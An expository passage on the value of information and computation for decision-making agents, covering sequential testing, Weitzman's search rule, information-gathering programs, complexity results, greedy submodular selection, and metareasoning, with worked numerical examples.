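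Better cost estimates can also help a short-sighted planner, without any change to its rewards. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* estimates the cost of reaching the goal from each belief state, including the sensing that the remaining plan will need. An irrelevant card doesn't change that cost. These estimates take longer to compute than simpler ones but shortened total planning time considerably, especially in tasks that required long and costly sequences of observations.

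## When should an agent stop looking and act?

Three kinds of limit could make the student stop inspecting a used car. A garage may charge her 50 for each inspection, which puts a price on every observation. She may have vouchers for exactly three inspections, which is a fixed budget. Or the seller may want an answer by Friday, which is a deadline. A discount on later rewards works like a soft deadline.

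If she pays for each inspection, she keeps whatever she doesn't spend, so a nearly useless inspection leaves her worse off. If she has vouchers instead, an unused one is worth nothing once she has decided, so she may as well use it even if she expects to learn very little. As Friday approaches, she should settle for weaker evidence, because she has less time to collect more.

### Wald's sequential test

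In 1943, while working on wartime problems at Columbia University, the statistician Abraham Wald devised a test in which the tester decides after each observation whether to take another. Suppose a large crate of screws came from one of two suppliers, with equal chances. Of the first supplier's screws, 80% are magnetic, and of the second's, 20% are. An inspector tests one screw at a time and keeps track of the likelihood ratio:

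Λ = P(results so far | first supplier) / P(results so far | second supplier)

Each magnetic screw multiplies Λ by 4, and each non-magnetic one divides it by 4. Under Wald's rule, the inspector keeps testing while Λ lies between a lower bound A and an upper bound B. She names the first supplier if Λ reaches B and the second if it reaches A. If she accepts a probability α of wrongly naming the first supplier and β of wrongly naming the second, the bounds are approximately:

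A = β / (1 − α) and B = (1 − β) / α

The bounds are approximate because the last observation can carry Λ past one of them, but here Λ can land on them exactly. If she accepts an error rate of 1 in 65 either way, the bounds are 1/64 and 64, and she stops when one kind of screw leads the other by three. The best rule in the tiger problem, to listen until one side led by three reports, was the same kind of test.

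| Plan | Chance of naming the wrong supplier | Average number of screws |
|---|---|---|
| Test until one kind leads by 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 |
| Test 5 screws and go by the majority | 5.8% | 5 |
| Test until one kind leads by 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 |
| Test 9 screws and go by the majority | 2.0% | 9 |
| Test until one kind leads by 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 |

Waiting for a lead of three produces fewer mistakes than testing nine screws and takes about half as many tests, because a fixed sample uses too many tests on clear cases and too few on unclear ones. In 52% of crates, the first three screws agree and the inspector can stop, whereas the nine-screw plan would have her test six more. When the nine screws split five to four, that plan forces her to choose despite a 20% chance of being wrong.

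Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true. Still, about 5% of crates require testing more than nine screws. The proof assumes that observations are independent and that there are only two possibilities. If the crate came from an unknown third supplier, half of whose screws were magnetic, the inspector would test nine screws on average before wrongly naming one of the other two suppliers.

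The bounds depend on how much a mistake costs compared with a test. Waiting for a lead of three instead of two means testing 1.9 more screws on average and lowers the error rate by 4.3 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if a mistake costs more than about 44 tests. Going on to a lead of four is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than about 154 tests. The bounds stay the same as testing continues, because an inspector with a given lead faces the same choice however many screws she has already tested. This is no longer true if she has a deadline. With time for only one more screw, she should stop at a lead of one, because a single result can't reverse her choice.

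### When a budget acts like a price

Now suppose the inspector has 1,000 crates and only 4,000 tests, which are free, and each mistake costs 100. She has more than enough tests to wait for a lead of two on every crate, but too few to wait for a lead of three. Her best plan is to wait for three on about 556 crates and two on the rest. One more test would let her use the stricter rule slightly more often, reducing her expected losses by 100 × 0.0434/1.905, or about 2.28.

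Economists call this figure the shadow price of a test. An inspector with no budget who paid 2.28 for each test would choose between the same two rules and have no preference between them. With 6,000 tests, the shadow price falls to 0.65, and she should wait for leads of three or four. In general, an agent can handle a budget by finding the price λ at which its spending just matches the budget, and then maximizing:

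Expected utility − λ × expected number of observations

This works because she can move tests from one crate to another. If a test would do more good on a different crate, she should move it there. She has the best plan when no such move helps.

The equivalence fails when there are only a few decisions. With one crate, the inspector can't use spare tests elsewhere. One test reduces her expected loss from 50 to 20. A second doesn't reduce it further, because it either confirms the first or leaves her with a tie. A third reduces it to 10.4. For an inspector with one test, one more would therefore be worth nothing, although two more would be worth 9.6. No price per test would lead her to plan for exactly two.

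A fixed price per test also matches a budget only on average. In the plan for 1,000 crates, a run of unclear crates could use up the tests early, so an inspector with a strict limit has to raise the price as her tests run low. She should lower it if she has many tests left and few crates to go, since unused tests are worthless at the end.

### Weitzman's rule for search

Wald's inspector had only one kind of test, but an agent that can look in several places also has to choose where to look next. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) solved this for the Pandora's box problem. The agent should open the closed box with the highest reservation price, and stop once the best prize it has found exceeds the reservation price of every closed box.

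To derive the reservation price, suppose the agent already holds a prize worth *z* and has one closed box left, with an unknown prize *x* inside and an opening cost of *c*. If it stops, it has *z*. If it opens the box, it can expect the average of the larger of *x* and *z*, minus *c*. It has no preference between these when:

z = E[max(x, z)] − c, or equivalently c = E[max(x − z, 0)]

The reservation price is the *z* that solves this equation. If a box contains a prize *R* with probability *p* and is otherwise empty, the expected improvement from opening it is p(R − z), so:

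z = R − c/p

Suppose each box costs 1 to open. Box A contains 10 with probability 0.5, and box B contains 25 with probability 0.1. A's reservation price is 10 − 1/0.5 = 8, and B's is 25 − 1/0.1 = 15. The agent should therefore open B first, even though A has the higher average prize (5, compared with 2.5 for B).

The agent opens B first and stops if it finds 25. Otherwise, it opens A, for an expected net gain of 5 − 1 = 4. The plan's expected value is −1 + 0.1 × 25 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.1.

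If it starts with A and finds 10, it should still open B, because 10 is below 15. It can then expect 10 − 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5. If A is empty, B is worth 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. Starting with A is therefore worth −1 + 0.5 × 10.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 5.0.

Both orders lead to the same final prize, which averages 7. The agent that starts with A always pays to open two boxes, while the agent that starts with B avoids the second fee one time in ten. This saving accounts for the whole difference of 0.1.

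A box's reservation price depends only on the prizes larger than that price. If B held 14 instead of nothing whenever it didn't hold 25, its average prize would be far higher, but its reservation price would still be 15. Weitzman explains that the only reason to open a box now, and not later, is the chance of a prize good enough to end the search. He concludes that an agent should investigate long shots early when their possible payoffs are large, even if they are unlikely to provide the final prize.

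In his example, a research department can develop either or both of two technologies. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10% per period. Alpha is cheaper, quicker, less risky and better on average, and developing it alone is worth 55.5, against 19.7 for omega alone. But if the department can develop both, starting with omega is worth slightly more than starting with alpha, 56.3 against 55.9.

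When opening a box takes time, and β is how much of a reward's value is left after the wait, the equation becomes:

c = β × E[max(x − z, 0)] − (1 − β) × z

The last term is what the agent loses by waiting to collect a prize it already holds. An agent that has already found something good loses more from a delay, whereas a fee is the same for every agent. With β = 0.9, the reservation prices of A and B fall to 6.4 and 6.6, so the agent should still start with B. With β = 0.8, they are 5.0 and 3.6, so it should start with A. Weitzman suggests that a high discount rate can partly stand in for a deadline.

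When every box could hold the same prize, the rule simplifies further to opening the box with the highest probability of success per unit of resources used. For example, someone looking for a lost key should start where the chance of finding it per minute of searching is highest.

### What the rule assumes

Weitzman warns that the rule depends heavily on its assumptions, one of which is that the boxes are independent. Suppose B can be full only when A is full, while each box's own probabilities stay the same. An agent that finds A empty now knows that B is empty too, and saves the second fee. Starting with A is still worth 5.0, but starting with B is worth only 4.6, so the order reverses. However, Adam (1999), in *Learning While Searching for the Best Alternative*, found that reservation prices remain optimal for a large class of rules by which a searcher might learn during the search.

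The agent must also be able to return to an earlier prize, which economists call free recall. A job seeker often can't, because offers expire. If opening box B meant giving up the 10 from box A, the agent should keep the 10 and stop, even though B's reservation price is 15. Starting with A would then be worth 4.75.

Weitzman's rule also requires that the agent be able to open the boxes in any order. Suppose the agent can reach box B only by paying 1 to open an outer box with no prize of its own. Under the rule, the agent would never open the outer box, because that box's reservation price is −1. But opening both boxes is worth −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, which is better than opening neither.

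If the agent may take a box without opening it, it should take A unopened after finding B empty, because there is nothing left to compare A with and looking inside would only waste the fee. This raises the plan's value from 5.1 to 6.0. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) shows that the option to take an unopened box can change both the order of inspection and when the agent should stop.

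The rule also fails when the agent can open only a limited number of boxes. An agent that can open only one should choose A, with an expected gain of 4, over B, with an expected gain of 1.5. Adding a surcharge for each opening can reproduce this limit. With a surcharge of 2, the agent would open A and leave B closed. But suppose there are three boxes like B and the agent may open two. With a surcharge below 1.5, an agent that found the first two empty would open the third, and with a surcharge above 1.5 it would open none. No surcharge can enforce the limit in this case, so the agent has to count its remaining openings.

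Weitzman lists further features the model leaves out, including opening several boxes at once, abandoning a project halfway, and collecting some reward before the search ends. He still considers the rule a useful rough guide to which projects to try first.

### When a little information is worth nothing

An agent can often vary the amount of information it gets continuously, for example by choosing the length of a test drive or the accuracy of an instrument. In *A Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (1984), the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that, under certain conditions, the marginal value of information is zero when the agent has none. If V(θ) is the expected utility of choosing with an amount θ of information, then V′(0) = 0. Since larger amounts can be valuable, this marginal value must rise over some range.

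Suppose the student can buy a verdict on the gearbox that is right with probability *q*, whether the car is sound or failing. She starts with a 0.2 probability that it is failing, and would walk away only if that probability rose above 1/3. A bad verdict raises it that far only if *q* is greater than 2/3. If *q* is lower, the verdict is worthless because she buys the car whatever the verdict says. When *q* is above 2/3, the verdict's value is 1,200*q* − 800, which reaches 400 for a perfect verdict.

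Suppose a perfect verdict from a garage is worth 400 to a buyer, and the garage charges for each percentage point of accuracy above 50. At 7 per point, a perfect verdict costs 350, so she buys it and gains 50. At 9 per point, it costs 450, and she buys no accuracy. Her demand jumps from nothing to the full 50 points as the price falls below 8, and no price makes her prefer an amount in between.

The result also covers agents that can adjust their actions by small amounts. Suppose someone must estimate a number that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and loses the square of the error. A verdict with accuracy *q* is worth (q − 1/2)² to her. A verdict that is 51% accurate is therefore worth 0.0001, while one that is 60% accurate is worth 0.01, a hundred times as much. Weak evidence changes her estimate only slightly, and because that estimate was already the best she could make without it, the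 gain is even smaller than the change. Knowing one's own cost in Howard's bidding problem had little value for the same reason.

*Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) sets out the conditions for this nonconcavity. Radner and Stiglitz assumed finitely many states and possible observations. The probabilities of the observations must also change smoothly as the amount of information rises from zero, and an agent with almost no information must act almost as it would with none, whatever it observes.

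These conditions fail in ordinary cases. If the student started at 1/3, she would be indifferent between buying and walking away, so even the weakest verdict would have some value because it would settle her choice. Smooth probabilities are also not enough if an observation can be rare but conclusive. For example, the stored fault code appears only in failing cars. If a scan finds the code in a fraction *d* of failing cars, the scan is worth 400d to her, which rises steadily from the first bit of scanning.

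Chade and Schlee conclude that the zero margin arises only under severe restrictions on the information available to the agent. They also think increasing returns of some kind are hard to rule out in any fairly general model. In several well-known models, an agent buys independent readings with normally distributed errors, and each additional reading is worth less than the last. But Chade and Schlee construct a payoff for which each additional reading is worth more. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition on the information alone that guarantees a zero margin for every agent, whatever the agent's preferences.

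The result also depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, measures it by how far an observation is expected to move the agent's beliefs, for example in bits, and lets the agent choose the most useful observation of each size. The first small amount is then always worth something, and each further amount of the same size is worth no more than the one before. The student could, for instance, arrange a 1% chance of a perfect verdict, which provides 0.0072 bits on average and is worth 4. If someone instead chose the least useful observation of each size for her, the first small amount would almost always be worthless.

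Both results are correct, and which one applies depends on which observations the agent can choose. Whitmeyer's agent can choose any observation, including one with a small chance of being conclusive. A car buyer who can only lengthen a test drive minute by minute is closer to the case that Radner and Stiglitz describe. The whole drive may be useful to her even if the first minute is worthless.

### Programs that buy information

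In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Massachusetts built programs that applied these ideas to online sources, which charge different fees and respond at different speeds. Grass and Zilberstein (1997), in *Planning Information Gathering Under Uncertainty*, describe a planner that helps a user decide whether to buy a piece of software. The planner has a model of how the software's features affect the user's utility, and a database of each source's fee and the probability that it will respond within a given time.

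The planner sends several queries at once and does not know which will be answered in time. It values the whole set of queries at a future time *t* as:

Σ P(exactly the features in S are known by t) × VOI(S) − cost of waiting until t − fees

The sum runs over every set S of features, and VOI(S) is the value of knowing all the features in S. The features' values can overlap, so adding them can overstate what the set is worth. In the example, a demonstration was worth 0.788 and the processor requirement 0.466, but knowing both was worth only 0.884.

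The planner finds the time when this total is highest. The marginal value of a new query is how much it would raise that maximum. The planner sends the queries with the highest marginal values and stops when waiting longer would lower the total. Because a source might not reply, the planner sometimes queries two sources for the same fact. In one run, it first asked about the demonstration and the processor, and later sent two queries about the product's features. After a review arrived at step 12, its estimate of what it could still achieve fell from 0.393 to 0.232, and it stopped at step 15.

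Grass and Zilberstein compared the planner with three other strategies in a simulation:

| Strategy | Average utility | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Always buy, without looking | 1.120 | 60% |
| Try to cover every feature, whatever its value | 2.090 | 62% |
| Planner | 3.055 | 76% |
| Perfect information, free and at once | 4.040 | 100% |

The planner achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over buying blindly, and the coverage strategy about one-third. The coverage strategy ignored both the value of each feature and the reliability of the sources, so the comparison can't show whether considering value or considering reliability helped the planner more. Some answers from the simulated sources were late or missing, but none were wrong.

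BIG, another program from the same university, read real web pages and recommended software. In *BIG*, Lesser, Horling and colleagues (1998) describe a search for a drawing program costing at most $200, with a preferred time limit of 20 minutes and no money for fees. BIG recommended Macromedia FreeHand, which usually cost $595, because it had found a cheaper academic version and did not identify it as a special edition. It had also collected information on a product called Bible Illustrator. More searching would not necessarily have corrected these errors, because BIG had misinterpreted the information it found.

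BIG chooses a schedule of steps, each with a range of possible costs, durations and contributions to the quality of the result. Reliability can matter more than average quality when later steps depend on earlier ones. In an example from Lesser, Horling and colleagues' *Sophisticated Information Gathering in a Marketplace of Information Providers*, BIG has a seven-minute deadline and must learn a product's name from a shop before it can look up a review. It chooses the shop with the lower expected quality because the other is more likely to fail, which would leave BIG without a name to look up.

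They then gave BIG ten minutes to find a word processor under $200, and ran the search ten times at each of five limits on fees. They invented the fees and quality scores for eight websites.

| Limit on fees | Amount spent | Products found | Quality of sources | Time in seconds | Most frequent recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 3 | 0.33 | 33 | Lotus FastSite, $99 (10 of 10) |
| $1 | $0.80 | 22 | 0.57 | 414 | Lotus Word Pro 97, $63.98 (6 of 10) |
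| $3 | $2.80 | 22 | 0.64 | 470 | Lotus Word Pro 97, $63.98 (8 of 10) |
| $6 | $6.00 | 54 | 0.83 | 1,041 | Word Pro 97 on CD, $59.19 (8 of 10) |
| $9 | $8.20 | 69.8 | 0.92 | 1,134 | Word Pro 97 on CD, $59.19 (10 of 10) |

Lesser and colleagues conclude that spending more on information leads to better recommendations. The first 80 cents clearly helped, because FastSite was a tool for publishing documents on the web, not a word processor. The case for spending more than that is weaker. Raising the spending from $0.80 to $6.00 improved the sources, but the usual recommendation was then a version of the same program that cost $4.79 less, a saving smaller than the extra $5.20 in fees. BIG's confidence in its choice also hardly changed, from 0.84 with the $1 limit to 0.85 with the $9 limit.

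BIG kept spending because its users had given it a budget. They told it to put 85% of the weight on quality and only 10% on cost, so it had little reason to save money within the limit. They also gave the ten-minute deadline little weight, and with the two largest budgets BIG took more than 17 minutes.

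## What if working out the value of information is itself too costly?

Working out the value of the test drive took six short steps, so the student could ignore the effort. But the effort grows quickly when an agent has to plan several observations in a row. Suppose the agent in the tiger problem chooses among three actions at every step (listen, open the left door, open the right door) and hears one of two reports after each. A conditional plan has to name an action for every possible sequence of reports. There are 27 such plans for two steps, 2,187 for three, about 14 million for four and more than 600 trillion for five.

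That agent can avoid the growth because only the lead matters, and the lead has few possible values. Many problems can't be summarized so simply, and finding the best plan for them may use more resources than the plan would save.

### How hard the exact calculation is

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the work grows with the size of the problem. These are the classes that matter here, roughly from easier to harder:

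| Class | What its problems are like |
|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size |
| NP | A proposed solution is quick to check, but may be slow to find |
| #P | The task is to count all the solutions |
| NP^PP | The task is to find a plan, and even checking one plan requires a count of this kind |
| PSPACE | A modest amount of memory is enough, but the work may take an enormous time |

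A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it is also in the class. Nearly all experts believe that complete problems for the harder classes take more than polynomial time to solve, but nobody has proved it.

In *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (1987), Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis showed that a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time if the agent always sees the state of the world. If the agent sees only partial evidence, as in a POMDP, the problem is PSPACE-complete. Even with unlimited time to calculate beforehand, an agent that has only polynomial time and memory while it acts most likely cannot follow the best plan in some of these problems.

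Settling for a simpler plan or an approximately optimal one helps only somewhat. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that choosing the best plan among those with a short description is NP^PP-complete. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, fast methods are unlikely to guarantee a plan within any constant factor of the best.

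Choosing observations can be hard even when they leave the world unchanged. In *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, Krause and Guestrin (2014) studied how the difficulty depends on how the uncertain quantities are connected. The problem is easy when they form a chain. One sensor's hourly temperature readings form a chain if, once the agent knows the readings at 9 and 11 o'clock, the other hours reveal nothing more about the temperature at 10. Each reading then splits the day into two parts that the agent can plan separately. Doubling the number of hours multiplies the work by only about eight.

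This advantage disappears in a slightly different structure, such as a disease that causes many symptoms, each independent of the others once the disease is known. Thirty yes-or-no tests have about a billion combinations of results, and each may call for a different treatment. Krause and Guestrin prove that even computing the value of a given set of tests is #P-complete in such models. Choosing the best set is NP^PP-complete in somewhat more general tree-shaped models, and also for just two sensors whose readings depend on each other. An agent can still estimate the value of a given set by simulating random results and averaging, which gives a small absolute error with a reasonable amount of computation.

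### Deciding what to think about

Metareasoning means deciding what to think about and when to stop. Conitzer and Sandholm analysed three forms of it, and their model of evaluating options applies equally to calculations and observations.

One form is dividing time among separate problems. A newspaper company has until 5 a.m. to improve the delivery routes in three cities, and knows exactly how much each hour of computing would save in each city. With five hours, it should spend three on the first city and two on the second, saving 2.5. With six hours, it should spend all six on the third city, saving 4. An extra hour can therefore change the whole allocation. The problem is NP-complete in general, but becomes easy if each additional hour on a city saves no more than the previous one. Many programs don't meet this condition because they need a set-up phase before they produce any improvement.

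Another form is choosing which options to examine. A robot can dig at one of three sites or not dig at all. Not digging is worth 1, and digging and finding nothing is worth 0. Site A has gold worth 5 with probability 1/8, site B has silver worth 3 with probability 1/2, and site C has copper worth 2 with probability 1/2. The robot has five units of time. The silver test takes three, and the gold and copper tests take two each. The silver and copper tests are always right, and the gold test is right 14 times out of 15.

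The robot should test for silver first. If it finds silver, it should test for gold, the only metal that could be worth more, and if it doesn't, it should test for copper. This plan is worth 2.28, while the best plan that starts with copper is worth 2.25 and the best that starts with gold is worth 2.23. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that choosing the first test is NP-hard even if every option allows at most one test and can only turn out to be worth −1, 0 or 1.

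The hardest form is choosing questions about a single unknown. A robot has reached a gap in the floor, which is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. Descending a staircase is worth 2, jumping a hole is worth 1, and walking away is worth 0. Any mistake destroys the robot, so it must be certain before it goes on. It can ask three questions:

- Am I inside a building? "Yes" is possible only for a staircase, and "no" for all three.
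- If I drop something, do I hear it land? "Yes" is possible for a staircase or a hole, and "no" for a hole or a canyon.
- Can I walk around the gap? "Yes" is possible for a staircase or a hole, and "no" for all three.

If two answers are possible, they are equally likely. With time for one question, the robot should ask whether it is inside, because neither of the other questions can settle the matter alone. With time for two different questions, it should start by dropping something, even though that would be useless on its own. If it hears a landing, it should then ask whether it is inside, and otherwise whether it can walk around the gap. This plan is worth 5/12, while starting with either of the other questions is worth at most 1/3.

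Conitzer and Sandholm prove that this problem is PSPACE-hard in general, and still NP-hard if every state allows only one answer to each question. They don't intend these results as an argument against metareasoning. The results describe the worst cases of large problems, and particular problems may be easy. But if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed, no method is both always fast and always optimal.

### Choosing one observation at a time

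A common shortcut, which computer scientists call greedy choice, is to take whichever observation adds the most now, and then repeat. It works reasonably well if returns diminish, meaning an observation never adds more after other observations than it would have before them. A measure with this property is called submodular.

Suppose a guard can switch on two of three cameras. The left camera covers rooms 1 to 6, the right one covers rooms 7 to 12, and the middle one covers rooms 3 to 9. A guard who chooses greedily starts with the middle camera, which covers seven rooms, and then adds the right one for three more. Those two cover 10 rooms, while the left and right cameras together would cover all 12.

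The loss has a limit. Let V\* be the most that any *k* observations can achieve, and V what the agent has achieved so far. Adding all the observations in the best set would raise the total to at least V\*. If returns diminish, at least one of them must therefore add (V\* − V)/k or more by itself, and the greedy choice adds at least as much. Each step closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap, so after *k* steps the agent has at least:

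[1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ] × V\* ≥ (1 − 1/e) × V\* ≈ 0.63 × V\*

George Nemhauser and colleagues proved this in 1978. The guarantee is 75% for two cameras and falls toward 63% as *k* grows. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a better fraction in general.

An agent usually sees each result before it chooses the next observation. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the guarantee to this case. Write Δ(e | ψ) for the average benefit of observation *e* after results ψ. The measure is adaptive submodular if:

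Δ(e | ψ) ≥ Δ(e | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all the results in ψ and possibly more

If this holds and no observation has a negative average benefit, greedy choice again achieves at least 63% of the value of the best conditional plan of the same length. A greedy agent that takes twice as many observations as the best plan achieves at least 86% of the plan's value.

Diminishing returns also reduce the amount of calculation needed. An observation's value can only fall as results arrive, so its old value is an upper limit on its new one. The agent can therefore rank observations by their old values and recalculate the top one. If its new value is still higher than all the old values below it, the agent can choose that observation without recalculating the others. Golovin and Krause found that this made greedy choice about 4 to 40 times faster in two problems with sensors. In 2010, David Tolpin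 and Solomon Shimony proposed a more general method, in which the agent recalculates an observation's value only when a better estimate seems worth the computing time. In their experiments, this saved a lot of computation and reduced the reward only slightly.

These guarantees do not apply to the value of information itself. Krause and Guestrin prove that it is not submodular, even in simple models, because an agent may need several observations before it changes its action. The robot at the gap is an example, and so are the two hidden coins, neither of which is worth looking at alone. Golovin and Krause show that in the worst cases no fast method comes close to the best plan. They describe a treasure hunt in which groups of observations together encode a location, so an incomplete group reveals nothing. Their framework also doesn't directly cover actions that change the state of the world.

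One response is to maximize a substitute that does have diminishing returns. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses information gain, measured in bits, and guarantees close to 63% of the largest possible gain. But maximizing bits can favor irrelevant information, as in the example of the playing card beside the tiger's doors.

*Efficient Online Learning for Optimizing Value of Information* (2017) builds on a measure called EC², which ignores distinctions that don't affect the decision. It links every pair of possibilities that call for different decisions, and counts how many links an observation is expected to cut, giving more weight to links between likelier possibilities. With two hidden coins, the possibilities are HH, HT, TH and TT. If the decision is whether to bet that the coins match, four pairs are linked. Seeing the first coin rules out two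 possibilities and cuts three links, and seeing the second cuts the last one. An agent that chooses greedily by this measure therefore looks at both coins. However, the measure treats all wrong decisions as equally bad. The agent would look at both coins even if the bet were worth only a penny, so it has to judge separately whether the bet justifies the resources spent looking.

In practice, greedy choice often does almost as well as the best plan. Krause and Guestrin compared the two for choosing which hours of the day to read a temperature sensor. The optimal methods reduced uncertainty by several percent more when there were few readings, and chose almost the same hours as greedy choice when there were many. The difference was larger in a task of locating regions of DNA by questioning an expert, where the optimal method made 25% fewer classification errors than greedy choice with six questions.

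### Putting a price on thinking

James Matheson proposed in 1968 that an agent could value calculations the way Howard had valued observations. I. J. Good independently suggested the same idea that year for controlling the search in a chess program. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts that Good later used the name "Type II rationality" for agents that optimally account for the resources that thinking uses. Type I rationality is ordinary maximization of expected utility, which ignores those resources.

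*Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) applies the idea to medical programs. It divides the value of running a program into the value of the best action the program leads to and the losses caused by the reasoning, such as a delay in treatment or a recommendation that the doctor cannot follow. The net value of computation is the increase in the action's value minus the increase in these losses.

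When delay does harm, a rough method can be worth more than a full analysis. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rough method takes 1 minute and improves the treatment by 60 points, a full analysis takes 20 minutes and improves it by 80, and each minute of delay reduces the benefit by 2 points. The rough method has a net value of 58 and the full analysis only 40. Horvitz remarks that tight limits can turn strict believers in probability theory into admirers of heuristics. In 1989, he, Gregory Cooper and David Heckerman tested the approach in Protos, a system that weighed further calculation against immediate action in urgent medical decisions.

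Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the standard definition of the value of computation in 1991. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes it as the expected improvement in the decision from performing a computation and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved.

Suppose option A is worth 10 for sure. Option B is estimated at 8, and the agent's uncertainty about it has a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 4. Without further thought, the agent takes A. A long calculation would settle B's value exactly. There is a 31% chance that B turns out to be better than A, and in those cases it is better by 2.56 on average. The benefit of the calculation is therefore:

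E[max(B − 10, 0)] ≈ 0.31 × 2.56 ≈ 0.79

The agent should do the calculation only if it costs less than 0.79. The next table shows how the benefit depends on the estimate and its uncertainty.

| Estimate of B | Standard deviation | Benefit of settling B's value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 8 | 2.29 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.60 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.03 |

Thinking is most valuable when the options have similar estimated values and the uncertainty is large. If B's estimated value were 12 instead of 8, the agent would initially prefer B, and the benefit would still be 0.79, this time because the calculation might lead it to switch to A.

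### Why a calculation is not an ordinary observation

The result of a calculation already follows from what the agent knows. Suppose someone wins 100 for saying correctly whether 8,633 is a prime number. The axioms of probability give every mathematical truth a probability of 1, so an agent that fully obeyed them would be certain that 8,633 is not prime (it is 89 × 97) and would gain nothing from trying to divide it. A real person might think the chances are even. Doing the division would then raise her expected winnings from 50 to 100, but ordinary probability theory cannot represent her uncertainty.

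Good dealt with this by allowing what he called dynamic probabilities, which can change through thought alone. Hay and colleagues' formal model similarly treats the result of each computation as a random quantity. An agent can estimate the probabilities of the results from experience, for example by recording how much earlier estimates of chess positions changed after another minute of analysis.

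This treatment gives up some of the protection the axioms provide. Anyone who has already done the division can offer the person a bet at even odds and be certain to win. But no agent with limited time can avoid such losses entirely, because it would have to know every consequence of its beliefs.

The estimates must also satisfy Skyrms's condition M, which means the agent can't expect further thinking to raise or lower them on average. Suppose a chess player estimates a sacrifice at 8, but knows from experience that analysis lowers such estimates by 2 on average. She should start from 6. If her alternative is worth 10 and the standard deviation is still 4, the benefit of analysing the sacrifice falls from 0.79 to 0.33. If she ignored her experience, she would spend too long analysing moves that look better than they are.

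### When to stop thinking

The formal model of Hay and colleagues is a planning problem in which the states are the results of the computations so far. At each point, the agent can run another computation at a cost of *c*, or stop and take the option with the highest estimated value. Any way of doing this has the value:

E[highest estimate when the agent stops] − c × E[number of computations]

Thinking cannot be worth more than perfect information, so under the best policy the average number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by *c*. For example, if perfect information is worth 0.79 and each computation costs 0.04, the agent should average no more than about 20 computations.

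This limit holds on average, but a particular case can exceed it. Hay and colleagues describe a choice between a known option and one whose success rate is either 1/3 or 2/3. As in Wald's test, only the difference between the numbers of simulated successes and failures matters. If successes and failures keep balancing out, the agent should continue simulating, even if it has already spent more on simulation than the whole decision is worth.

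An agent that uses one-step lookahead tends to stop too early, for the same reason as in the tiger problem. Suppose it can work out B's value in ten steps, each of which costs 0.04 and removes a tenth of the original variance (the square of the standard deviation). The first step alone would change the estimate only slightly and is worth 0.03, so the agent never starts, even though all ten steps together cost 0.40 and are worth 0.79.

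One-step lookahead is still useful as a check. Hay and colleagues prove that if it recommends another computation, so does the best policy. They also prove that if it would recommend stopping now and in every situation that could follow, stopping is right. In some problems, the second result gives a firm limit on the number of computations. Suppose an agent is comparing an option with a known success rate λ to one whose rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. It should run at most λ(1 − λ)/c − 3 simulations, where c is the utility lost per simulation. If λ is 0.6 and c is 0.001, the limit is 237.

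Choosing among computations differs from a bandit problem, though some game programs treat it as one. A bandit player avoids a bad machine because playing it loses money, but simulating a bad move takes no more computation than simulating a good one. A program that uses bandit rules therefore too rarely simulates moves that look poor but might turn out better. Bandit rules also don't specify when the agent should stop computing.

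Not every such problem has a Gittins index. In an example from Hay and colleagues, option 1 is worth either 1.5 or −1.5 and option 2 is worth either 1.75 or 0.25, with equal chances. Examining an option reveals its value but reduces the agent's payoff by 0.2, and the agent may take an option without examining it. If a third option is known to be worth 0, examining option 1 first is best (an expected payoff of 1.05, compared with 1.01 for starting with option 2). If the third option is known to be worth 1, examining option 2 first is best (1.20, compared with 1.14). The best option to examine first depends on what else is available, so no fixed score for each option can always give the right order.

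Hay and colleagues propose a compromise called the blinkered policy. It considers any number of further computations, but only on one option at a time. In simulations with 25 options, it clearly outperformed one-step lookahead and several other rules over a wide range of costs.

Hay and colleagues also tested a related rule in the game of Go on a small 9 × 9 board. They modified the program Pachi to choose top-level simulations by an upper limit on their value, stop when that limit fell below a threshold, and save the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64% of its games against the version with the usual bandit rule. The advantage was smaller when simulations were very scarce or very plentiful. They did not use Pachi's strongest engine, because its extra features would have obscured the comparison.

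A program can also learn when to think. In *Learning to select computations*, Frederick Callaway and colleagues note that the benefit of a computation, followed by the best further thinking, lies between its one-step value and the value of perfect information. For the ten-step calculation of B's value, these limits are 0.03 and 0.79. Their method estimates the benefit as a weighted average of quantities like these, and finds good weights by trying different ones on many practice problems. It performed nearly as well as possible on problems of when to stop, which option to examine and how to plan ahead.

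### Deciding how to decide

Calculating the value of a computation is itself a computation, so an agent that wants to justify doing it would have to calculate whether it is worthwhile, and so on without end.

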